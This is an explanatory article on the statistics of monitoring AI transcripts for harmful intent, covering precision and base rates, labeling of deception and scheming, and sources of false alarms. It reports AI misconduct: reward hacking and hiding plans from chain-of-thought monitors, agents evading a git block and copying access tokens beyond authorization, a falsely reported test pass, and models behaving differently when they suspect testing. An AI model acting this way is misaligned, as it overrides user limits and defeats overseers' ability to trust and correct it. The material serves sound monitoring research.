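# Base rates and false alarms when monitoring AI transcripts for signs of harmful intent

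## What a monitor reads and how its errors are counted

Transcript monitoring is the automated search of AI session records for signs that a model, or the person using it, intends harm. Companies that develop large language models do it, as do outside evaluators. Developers accumulate millions of session records, and a single record can be very long when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task on its own by running commands and editing files. People can't read them all, so a program called a monitor, usually a language model itself, reads them first and selects a small share for people or other programs to review.

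The main difficulty is that sessions in which a model intends harm seem to be very rare, while harmless sessions often contain alarming language, such as when a programmer asks how to kill a process or a novelist asks for a poisoner's monologue. As a result, a monitor that seldom misjudges any one record can still raise many alarms, nearly all of them false. This problem is well known in screening for rare diseases and detecting intruders on computer networks, and the arithmetic used in those fields applies to AI almost unchanged.

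### Inside a transcript

A transcript is the full record of one AI session. It begins with the prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions and whatever the user typed. It then records the model's tool calls (commands to other software, such as a request to open a file), their results, and the model's replies. For most current models, it also includes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.

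Developers read the chain of thought because actions alone can be hard to interpret. If an agent delivers 10,000 lines of code with a flaw in them, a reviewer who has only the code must find the flaw and then decide whether it is a mistake or sabotage. A line of reasoning that states the plan can show both where the flaw is and whether it was deliberate.

The method came to prominence in early 2025. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) described a test on a model still in training. The model received partly finished code and had to make all the unit tests (small automatic checks on the code) pass. Sometimes it cheated, for instance by adding a function that made the test software skip every test. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model collects the reward for success without doing the work. OpenAI used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model,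 as the monitor, with only a simple prompt. One version of the monitor saw only the actions of the model in training. Another also saw its chain of thought and caught far more of the cheating, because the reasoning was often blunt, with typical lines such as "Let's hack."

Cheating was common in this experiment, though. During training the agent discovered two hacks that affected nearly all of its environments, and spotting behavior that frequent is much easier than finding one bad session in a hundred thousand. OpenAI also tried to train the agent not to cheat by lowering its reward whenever a monitor that saw only its reasoning caught a plan to cheat. The agent cheated less often, but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

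*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), published later that year by a large group of researchers from rival companies and from government and nonprofit institutes, explains why monitoring a model's written reasoning works at all. A Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, can do only so many steps of reasoning in sequence before it has to write something down, so on hard tasks the written text serves as working memory. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, though training could change this tendency. Because developers usually reward only the final answer, the reasoning can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. Even so, Korbak and colleagues warn that the visible reasoning may look benign while the incriminating part stays hidden.

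### One call to a monitor

To run a monitor, a program collects the whole transcript, or one stretch of it if the session is long. It adds an instruction that describes the behavior to look for and the form the answer should take, such as a number from 0 to 100 for how suspicious the transcript looks. The monitor model processes the instruction and transcript together and writes its answer, and the program extracts the number, called the score. The program flags the transcript if the score is above a threshold that the developer chose beforehand. Some monitors answer only yes or no, in which case the threshold is implicit in the instruction and harder to adjust.

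A score barely over the threshold produces the same flag as one far above it. If the developer raises the threshold, the monitor flags fewer harmless transcripts but also misses more real cases of harmful intent.

The effect of a flag depends mostly on when the monitor runs. Some monitors work during the session and can stop an action before it happens. Claude Code, a programming agent from the developer Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) checks each tool call before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the targets as actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic keeps tool results out of what the classifier reads, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate it. The classifier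 judges how dangerous an action is, not what the model intends. When it blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user, so a false alarm often does no more than delay the task. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that even a monitor with a high false-positive rate can be useful where the model can easily try again.

Other monitors work after the fact. OpenAI runs one over the coding agents that its own staff use. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months, and that members of the company's safety and security teams reviewed the alerts it escalated. This allows a slower and more thorough reading, but the action has already happened. Each false alarm also takes up a person's time, so counting errors matters most for this kind of monitor.

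### Counting the errors

Suppose that a developer runs a monitor over a million transcripts. Ten of them are real cases, meaning that the model had a purpose to cause harm or to deceive its overseers, and the rest are harmless. The monitor flags 90% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless transcripts. The figures are illustrative. Each transcript falls into one of four cells, here with rounded counts:

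| | Real case | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| Unflagged | 1 | 989,990 | 989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

All the standard measures come from this table.

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all transcripts that are real cases: 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags: 9 in 10, or 90%.
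- Specificity is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor leaves unflagged: 99%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags. It equals one minus specificity, here 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are real cases: 9 in 10,009, or about 0.09%.
- The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate: 90% over 1%, or 90.

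Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one column of the table, while precision is calculated from the top row, which includes both columns. Because the harmless column is almost 100,000 times as large as the other, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate is wrong in more than 99.9% of its flags.

The general formula takes a few lines. Let N be the number of transcripts, p the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. There are Np real cases, of which the monitor flags Nps. There are N(1 − p) harmless transcripts, of which it flags N(1 − p)f. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels:

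precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.00001, s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the formula gives 0.000009 / 0.0100089, or about 0.09%, as in the table. It is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, applied to a test with two outcomes. Vrieze's *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* derives the same expression for psychological tests, where precision is called positive predictive value.

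Odds make the calculation easier to do in one's head. Dividing true flags by false flags gives

ps / ((1 − p)f) = (p / (1 − p)) × (s / f)

The odds of a real case after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the example, a flag multiplies the odds by 90, from 1 to 99,999 to about 1 to 1,111. The flag is quite informative, but the transcript is still almost certainly harmless. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), a paper on the statistics of suspected medical misconduct, works through an example of a disease test with the same likelihood ratio. A person who tests positive is over 11 times more likely to be well than ill, which implies a prevalence of about 1 in 1,000. Real cases in the monitoring example are a hundred times rarer than that, so the odds against a flagged transcript being a real case are about a hundred times longer.

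Lowering the false-positive rate would raise precision far more than improving sensitivity would. Perfect sensitivity would add one true flag to the nine and leave the 10,000 false flags unchanged. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would leave about 1,000 false flags and raise precision to 0.9%. For half of all flags to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

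Precision therefore depends on both the monitor and the transcripts it reads. The same monitor would be right in 98.9% of its flags on a test set in which half the transcripts are real cases, but in only 48% if one transcript in a hundred is a real case, and 8% if one in a thousand is. Readers need to combine a developer's published error rates with the prevalence of real cases to work out what share of flags are correct.

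*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) makes this comparison for lie detectors, which US agencies use to question criminal suspects and to screen their own employees. If each suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty, 81% of the suspects flagged by a test that catches half of all deceptive people are in fact deceptive. If one in 1,000 employees is deceptive, only 0.4% of the employees flagged by the same test are. Across the range of cases the council calculated, the base rate affected the ratio of false to true alarms more than either the test's accuracy or the choice of threshold did. The council concluded that success in criminal investigations does not by itself justify using the polygraph for screening. The same caution applies to a monitor that did well on a test set full of real cases.

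### The base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is judging what a piece of evidence shows without allowing for how rare the thing in question is. Someone who hears that a monitor catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts may well make this mistake and expect about nine in ten flags to be correct.

Psychologists were writing about this problem by the 1950s. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, examined the tests that clinicians used to classify patients and predict their outcomes. They held that an efficient test must allow more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They could not tell whether most published tests met this standard, because the literature "virtually never" reported base rates. They also noticed that clinicians treated the probability of a sign given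 a disorder as though it were the probability of the disorder given the sign, an error that *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* later confirmed by experiment. In the monitoring example, those two probabilities are 90% and 0.09%, respectively.

Meehl and Rosen's standard is hard to meet when a condition is rare. The monitor in the example classifies 989,999 of the million transcripts correctly, or 99.0%. A program that never flags anything gets 999,990 right, or 99.999%. The monitor can still be useful, because the other program misses all ten real cases and one missed case may do more damage than thousands of false alarms. Overall accuracy is therefore the wrong measure to report.

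Training in a field does not protect people from the base-rate fallacy. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) discusses a breast-cancer screening problem in which 1% of the women screened have cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. In an earlier study, 95 out of 100 physicians estimated that chance at between 70% and 80%.

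How general the fallacy is remains disputed. Many psychologists took results like this as evidence that the human mind neglects base rates by nature, while Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attribute the error to presenting the problem in percentages. In their version, a physician has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a disease. Eight of those 10 had a certain symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. A new patient with the symptom therefore has an 8 in 103 chance of having the disease, and there is no need to consider the base rate separately because the counts already include it. When problems came in this form, people without statistical training reached up to half of their answers by correct Bayesian reasoning. They reached the rest some other way, so using counts does not eliminate the error. Counts are still the better way to report a monitor's results, because "nine real cases among 10,009 flags"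 is harder to misread than a sensitivity and a specificity.

The closest precedent for AI monitoring comes from computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that together log a million audit records a day. Two intrusions occur on a typical day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. If instead its false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited much more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognizes intrusions. Of the detectors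 with published results at the time, a few came close to the required false-positive rate, and several had rates ten to a thousand times too high.

Axelsson also worried about how false alarms affect the people who respond to them. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would have stopped trusting an alarm entirely by the time half of its warnings were false, though nobody had yet tested this in computer security. Similarly, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when AI agents ask permission for every command, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. A reviewer in the million-transcript example would read about 1,100 false flags for every real one, and may dismiss the real case as quickly as the others even though the monitor flagged it correctly.

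Axelsson's calculation assumes that ten audit records make up one event, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day. If the same rate applied to single records, there would be 1,000. Axelsson called this the unit-of-analysis problem and left it for future work. Developers of AI monitors face it too, since they can count whole sessions or single tool calls, and the prevalence and false-positive rate in the formula must use the same unit.

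## Deciding what counts as harmful intent and what to count

Precision and prevalence both depend on which transcripts count as real cases, and that judgment can determine the result. For example, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the agents' limits. None reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI designed for rarer and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

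### Six kinds of alarming content

A model can write about harm without intending any. It may quote a threat, explain how a fraud works or write dialogue for a villain. It may also consider and then reject a harmful option in its chain of thought, such as deleting a test that keeps failing. Neither is harmful intent, though both can use the same words as a real plan.

A model can make a false statement through honest error, without knowing that it is false. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in AI agents, separates such errors from deception in coding tasks. Evaluators run hidden tests after the agent has finished. If the agent saw only passing tests and reported them accurately, a failure in the hidden tests counts as an error in the code. A case counts as deception only if the transcript contains evidence that the agent knew of a failure, or of work or checks it had not done,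 and contradicted this in its final report.

Agents also take reckless shortcuts. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, define overeagerness as surprising, sometimes reckless action that goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect, taken in pursuit of the user's own goals. They cite cases that developers have disclosed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on the version-control program git by giving the command another name. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, though the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats overstepping an authorization as a distinct failure that can occur even when the agent has no reward to game.

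Recklessness is hard to classify because the agent may know that it is breaking a rule. Anthropic reports that its analyses of Mythos 5's internal workings indicate that the model is aware that reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Some cases also fall between recklessness and error. For example, Anthropic's investigation of a set of cybersecurity incidents found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

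Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another party to bring about some outcome. They adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. Of the three examples, only a poker player's bluff is strategic, because the player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes.

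Scheming also involves a goal of the model's own. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) require both misalignment, meaning goals that differ from what the developers or deployers intend, and covertness, meaning concealment from human oversight. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise separates scheming from reward hacking and other ways of satisfying a request literally but not as intended. Anthropic made a similar distinction for Claude Mythos Preview. It did not believe that the model had "dangerous coherent goals," though it had seen that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

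If harmful intent means a purpose to cause harm or deceive overseers, it includes scheming but excludes talk about harm, harmful options the agent considered but rejected, and errors. Recklessness needs an explicit rule because a reckless agent means to get past a restriction but does not mean to do harm.

### One transcript, five labels

In an invented transcript, a user asks an agent to fix the payment code of an online shop and report back when all 41 tests pass. The agent's chain of thought begins with a plan to kill the orphaned child processes from an earlier run. The agent considers deleting one slow test and decides that the user would object. It finds that a settings file is read-only, changes the file's permissions and edits it. Then it runs the tests, and 40 pass while one times out. The agent reasons that the timeout is probably a network problem and that mentioning it would only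 delay the release. It reports that all 41 tests pass.

| Definition of a real case | Label | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Violent or deceptive language | Real case | "Kill the orphaned child processes" |
| Action beyond what the user authorized | Real case | The change of file permissions |
| False statement to the user | Real case | 40 tests passed, not 41 |
| Deliberate deception | Real case | The reasoning about the timeout |
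| Scheming | Harmless | The agent was pursuing the user's goal |

Four of the definitions give the transcript the same label, but for unrelated reasons, and small changes to the transcript would make their labels differ. If the test log had ended before the timeout, the final report would be just as false but would count as an honest error. If the agent had admitted the timeout, only the first two definitions would still apply.

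The last row is also debatable. The user presumably wanted working software more than a reassuring message, so a strict reader could call the agent's goal misaligned and its silence covert. Shaffer Shane and colleagues count misleading a person with untrue information as scheming if it serves a misaligned goal. Two careful reviewers using this definition could therefore disagree about this transcript.

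The label also depends on how much of the transcript the reviewer sees. *Trilemma* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents sent messages about which of two tasks an employee called Alice should take. A judge (a language model that assigns labels) read each record first without the agent's reasoning and then with it. Some agents argued for a task using true statements chosen for effect. In one case, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that Alice's honest assessment "actually cuts the other way," because she felt unprepared. A judge without the reasoning could not have seen that the agent knew this.

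### Rules for doubtful cases

*Scheming in the wild* applies its definition to public reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 on the strength and credibility of its evidence of scheming or related behavior. To count, a post had to score at least 5, which required a transcript or screenshot and a scheming-related explanation more plausible than a mundane one. The researchers told the model to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain, and to "default to mundane error" when it could not tell error from scheming.

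895 posts scored 5 or more. After the researchers merged reports of the same event, 698 incidents remained, of which 516 scored exactly 5. A cutoff of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a cutoff of 7 would have left 30. The category is also wider than scheming itself, because misalignment or covertness alone can qualify. In the one incident that scored 8, the maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent then published a blog post shaming the maintainer. This was manipulative and contrary to its deployer's intentions, but the agent did it openly.

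Treating odd behavior as error by default makes sense when most of it is error. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that even the worst harms they found, including deleted databases, may have resulted from agents misreading instructions. But a model that could disguise sabotage as a mistake would benefit from the same default. The researchers expect mundane explanations to become less plausible for some behaviors as models grow more capable, so the right default may change.

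*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) also resolves doubt in the model's favor. Its judge may flag an answer only if it can identify who would be misled, what false belief the answer would create, and what evidence suggests a deliberate attempt rather than a mistake. The judge's instructions list ten innocent explanations, including ordinary error, openly harmful advice, transparent fiction, and deception the model considered but abandoned.

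The judge also has separate labels for deception that the model originates and deception that instructions or the pressure of a scenario induce. If a user asks for a made-up excuse to send to an employer and the model writes one, the intent to deceive began with the user. In a set of 100 ethical dilemmas, the judge flagged at most 1% of three models' answers when the instructions did not ask for anything false, and between 64% and 100% when they asked for a false answer. Asad and colleagues merged the labels into a single yes or no, which suited their question of how confident deceptive answers sound. A developer who did the same when measuring models' own intent could end up counting answers in which the model was only following instructions.

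Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt that any such rule can reliably identify strategic deception. They discuss a model that learned to summarize loan applications under a reward that favored certain nationalities and a penalty for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe disfavored applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The model may have been hiding its bias deliberately, or it may only have picked up a habit of harsher wording, and the summaries could look the same either way. To find out, researchers would have to vary the model's situation and beliefs and see whether its behavior changed. It is similarly unclear whether a model prompted to play a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone or is following instructions in a story.

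Developers can't run such experiments on every transcript, so in practice they label visible evidence of intent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider labels based on the chain of thought sound for current models, but doubt that this will always be enough. Recording how close each decision was lets readers count the clear cases separately. Lim and Neo, for example, had their judges mark a verdict as a "tough call" when the agent's action was near the limit of what the user had allowed.

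### Errors in the labels

People and judges misapply even an agreed definition. For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a benchmark of deception in software work, two researchers independently labeled 100 responses and agreed on 92% of one group and 90% of the other. The best of three candidate judges matched the final human labels 94% of the time. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), the judge labeled the symptoms, causes and outcomes of misalignment with an average accuracy of 82%.

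The errors often have a few recurring causes. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had one AI agent try to win another's agreement by persuasion, deception or coercion, while a language model flagged statements that the scenario's documents contradicted. An audit of 104 transcripts found that 23% of these false-claim flags were wrong. In the main types of error, the agent had

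- relayed text that a tool returned,
- stated a role that its instructions gave it,
- repeated a document it had received,
- said that it could not alter the submission under review, or
- stated a hedged fact too firmly.

The researchers then removed every finding of these types from the full data. These made up only 6% of the total (5,843 of 91,114), so either many errors had other causes or the audited transcripts had more errors than average.

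Smith, Guo and colleagues also asked each agent afterwards whether it had said anything it believed was false. When the instructions were to persuade without lying, 57% of transcripts still contained a false claim after the corrections, but the agent also admitted to a falsehood in only 18%. They treat the admitted cases as a lower bound on deliberate deception. The rest could be deception or error.

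Human reviewers did not settle the matter. Paid annotators approved 85% of the false-claim findings they saw, and two annotators reviewing the same finding agreed 77% of the time. But Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.01. Because annotators marked most findings "correct", two of them answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about as often. Model judges can also differ widely. When Asad and colleagues gave four of them identical instructions and the same 600 responses, kappa between pairs ranged from 0.39 to 0.80.

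Error rates like these may be tolerable when half the cases are positive, but not when the condition is rare. Suppose that 100 transcripts in a million are real cases, and a reviewer labels them all with a 1% chance of error on each. The reviewer correctly labels 99 of the real cases, but also labels 9,999 harmless transcripts as real. The measured prevalence is 10,098 in a million, about a hundred times the true figure. If there were no real cases, the reviewer would still report 10,000. If there were twice as many, the reviewer would report 10,196, an increase of only about 1%, so the measured prevalence barely depends on the true one.

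These labels would also make even a perfect monitor look useless. It would flag exactly the 100 real cases, but it would seem to have caught only 99 of 10,098, a sensitivity of about 1%.

A second, independent review of the 10,098 positives, with the same 1% error rate, would leave 98 real cases and about 100 false ones. But the audit in *Inter-Agent Influence* suggests that errors recur for the same reasons, so a second reviewer with the same instructions may well repeat them. Errors can also distort comparisons. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that in simulated tests of whether models would commit murder, an earlier judge overcounted by about a factor of two, and by different amounts for the groups being compared.

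In *Confidently Deceptive*, 94% of the judge's flags were correct according to human labels, but the paper's other figures imply that about two-thirds of the test answers were deceptive. The judge's precision would be far lower where real cases are rare, as any monitor's would.

### From statements to whole transcripts

After fixing the labels, a developer still has to choose what to count, which is Axelsson's unit-of-analysis problem. The unit can be a single statement, a completion (one output from one call to the model), a transcript, an account or a whole model. An agent usually produces a new completion each time a tool returns a result, so a session contains many completions. *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of real coding sessions, contains 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session.

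Suppose that a monitor reads each completion separately and flags a transcript if it flags any completion in it. Let f be the false-positive rate per completion and k the number of completions. The monitor leaves a single harmless completion unflagged with probability 1 − f. If its errors are independent, it leaves all k unflagged with probability (1 − f)^k. The share of harmless transcripts that it flags is therefore

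1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 0.001 and k = 200, this is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

| Completions per transcript | Harmless transcripts flagged, at 0.1% per completion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 60 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

Mistaking a false positive rate per completion for a rate per transcript can make a monitor seem far better than it is. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless completions and is run on 10,000 transcripts of 200 completions each, including one real case, which it catches. It will also flag about 1,800 harmless transcripts, for a precision of about 0.06%. Someone who applied the 0.1% to transcripts would expect only ten false flags and a precision of about 9%. To keep the false positive rate at 0.1% per transcript, the developer would need a rate of about five in a million per completion.

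In practice, errors probably cluster. If a novelist spends a whole session on a poisoning scene, the monitor may flag many completions in that session and none in the next. A false-flag rate of 0.1% per completion produces an average of 0.2 false flags per harmless transcript, however they are distributed. The monitor would flag 2% of harmless transcripts if each affected transcript had ten false flags, but only 0.1% if every completion in an affected transcript were flagged.

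Lim and Neo offer some indirect evidence of clustering. They had an AI auditor continue ten real coding sessions with each combination of three models and three scenarios, making 90 audits, and a judge scored how realistic each audit looked. Differences between the original sessions accounted for 92% of the variance in the scores, while model and scenario accounted for less than 1%. The study measured realism rather than harm and used only ten sessions, but it shows that a judge's verdicts on the same session need not be independent. The formula therefore cannot replace running the monitor on whole harmless transcripts and counting how many it flags.

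Longer transcripts can also make harm easier to detect. If a monitor catches half of all harmful completions and a harmful transcript contains three of them, it will flag the transcript 87.5% of the time, again assuming independence. Extra length doesn't improve detection when only one completion is harmful.

The same conversion applies to accounts. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless transcripts and a harmless user has 500 of them, the chance that at least one will be flagged is 99.3%, again if errors are independent. A company that investigated every account with a flag would investigate nearly all its heavy users.

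A claim of scheming is about a model, and one model produces a very large number of transcripts. A single confirmed case would be a reason to distrust the same model in its other sessions, but a single unconfirmed flag would not, because any realistic false-positive rate will produce thousands of such flags for every widely used model.

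## Measuring how often harmless transcripts look alarming

Harmless transcripts are so plentiful that a developer can measure a monitor's false-positive rate on its own traffic without first finding any transcripts that show harmful intent. The developer runs the monitor on a sample, has people read the flagged transcripts and some of the unflagged ones, and works out what triggered each false alarm.

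### Drawing the sample and reading it

The sample should be random, and the monitor should run with the same instruction and threshold that it will have in practice. With p for prevalence, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate, as before, the share of all transcripts that the monitor flags is

flag rate = ps + (1 − p)f

If one transcript in 100,000 is a real case and the monitor catches 90% of those, real cases add only 0.0009 percentage points to the flag rate. If the monitor flags 1% of all transcripts, its false-positive rate is then 0.999%, so the flag rate and the false-positive rate are nearly the same when real cases are this rare.

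The flag rate and the false-positive rate differ if the monitor is looking for something broader than harmful intent, because milder misbehavior is much more common. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find no harmful intent, but in 100 the agent did something reckless. The false-positive rate matches the 1% flag rate if the target is harmful intent, but is about 0.9% if the target is misbehavior of any kind.

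The reviewers then read 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find reckless acts in two. At that rate, the monitor missed about 200 reckless transcripts and caught only about a third of all the reckless ones. Because the estimate rests on just two transcripts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from roughly 25 missed transcripts to 700. The reviewers learn almost nothing about harmful intent from this sample, because it is probably too rare to turn up, but they do learn whether the monitor overlooks more common kinds of trouble.

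Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes reading of this kind. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and from automated behavior tests. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not rely on a model's scores, and they did not find many important misses. The reading did not cover everyday use by Anthropic's staff.

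A sample can leave out relevant transcripts before anyone runs a monitor on it. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. It had used AI agents to find these transcripts, but they missed a further set with internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident.

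Random sampling also has to use the same unit as the rate being estimated. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled user turns uniformly, so their rates are per turn, and a conversation with 50 turns was 50 times as likely to contribute as a conversation with one. They left out business customers, staff, programming agents, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results describe little beyond consumer chat. For the typical kind of misbehavior they tracked, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, so a sample from a single week could mislead. Changes to the developer's standing instructions may explain part of this variation.

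### What sets off a false alarm

The last step is to sort the false alarms by cause. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), which concerns attacks on computer networks, observes that false positives in practice are rarely random and come from legitimate work that resembles an attack. For example, an engineer dealing with an outage may request emergency access and open sessions on live machines, much as an intruder with stolen credentials would. The researchers generated artificial activity logs and included examples of such work, each with its own label, so that they could trace every false alarm to a cause. Real transcripts have no such labels, so reviewers have to add them. Six causes are likely to be common in AI transcripts.

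The most obvious harmless transcripts that look alarming come from work whose subject is harm. A security engineer asks for code that exploits a known flaw, to check that a patch works. A nurse asks what dose of insulin would be fatal, to set the alarm on a pump. A chemistry teacher asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. A monitor that reacts to the topic will flag all three.

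Developers already test for over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. Two of these tests, XSTest and OKTest, consist of harmless prompts with alarming words. *TERM* (2026) describes a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and reports how often several detectors raised false alarms on the two tests. Three of the detectors falsely flagged between 3.88% and 5.09% of the prompts. The researchers had set the thresholds to allow at most 5% on other harmless material, so the alarming words seem to have caused few extra false alarms. These detectors track signals inside the model as it writes, however, and a monitor that reads the text could do worse. The unit of counting mattered here too, since one detector flagged fewer prompts than another but more of the writing steps.

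A monitor with a narrow target can raise very few false alarms, even on dangerous subjects. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on the traffic of contractors who supply human feedback for training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, and the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the recording of flags. Anthropic later used another model, Sonnet 5, to check the transcripts it had kept. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a 2026 commentary, reports that apart from deliberate tests of the safeguards, Sonnet 5 flagged 62 transcripts, none of which showed concerning misuse. If Anthropic had kept most of the traffic, that is about one false alarm per two million exchanges. This rate applies to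 monitoring users' intent, and it does not show how many real cases the monitor would have caught.

Fiction and role play can also make harmless transcripts look alarming. For example, a user writing a thriller might ask the model to speak as a ship's computer that is turning against its crew, and the model might write, "They must not learn that I control the airlocks." A monitor that sees only the model's output, and not the user's request, may not be able to tell that this is dialogue. A long role play can contain many such lines.

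A monitor can also flag a transcript in which the agent considers a harmful option and rejects it. An agent might write, "I could hard-code the expected answer, but that would defeat the purpose." The first half of that sentence could appear unchanged in a transcript where the agent cheated.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how often monitors flag transcripts in which the agent refuses to do harm. They generated transcripts in which a user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and the agent carries it out. Then they made copies that begin identically but end with the agent refusing at the first harmful step. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts. When instructed to judge the agent's actions, most of the models used as monitors still flagged between 28%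 and 48% of the refusals. When the monitors judged the conversation as a whole, all but one model gave the refusal message itself a suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10, because of a description of harm that the agent had just declined to do.

The users in these transcripts were asking for something harmful, so the flags are false alarms only about the agent. A developer looking for dangerous users might want all of these flags. The transcripts are also synthetic, and one model wrote all the agent's replies, so the percentages may not apply to real traffic.

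Whether flagging a misaligned action that a model considered but rejected counts as a false alarm depends on the developer. Anthropic lists as a weakness of one monitor that it sometimes misses these cases, even when the signal is clear enough that Anthropic would like to catch them. Wanting to catch them is reasonable, because it is useful to know if a model keeps considering sabotage. But these flags should be counted separately, because the model did nothing wrong.

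### Remarks about being tested

Models sometimes write that they may be in a test. Monitors look for such remarks because a scheming model would have a reason to behave better under observation. The concern has some experimental support. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding this kind of reasoning to a model's chain of thought, or removing it, changed how often the model acted covertly. In ordinary use, though, the remark is often innocent, as when a student pastes in an exam question and the model correctly writes "this looks like a test."

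Williams and colleagues provide the best figures for ordinary traffic. They measured test awareness in conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test or real use. One monitor searched the chain of thought for explicit reasoning that the model was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Another searched for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model's overseers will check or score it. The researchers compared the results with those from two groups of alignment tests, one for scheming and one for reward hacking.

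| Sign of test awareness | Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges the session to be a test | 5.38% | 98.9% or more |
| Metagaming in the chain of thought | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |
| Explicit reasoning about an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |

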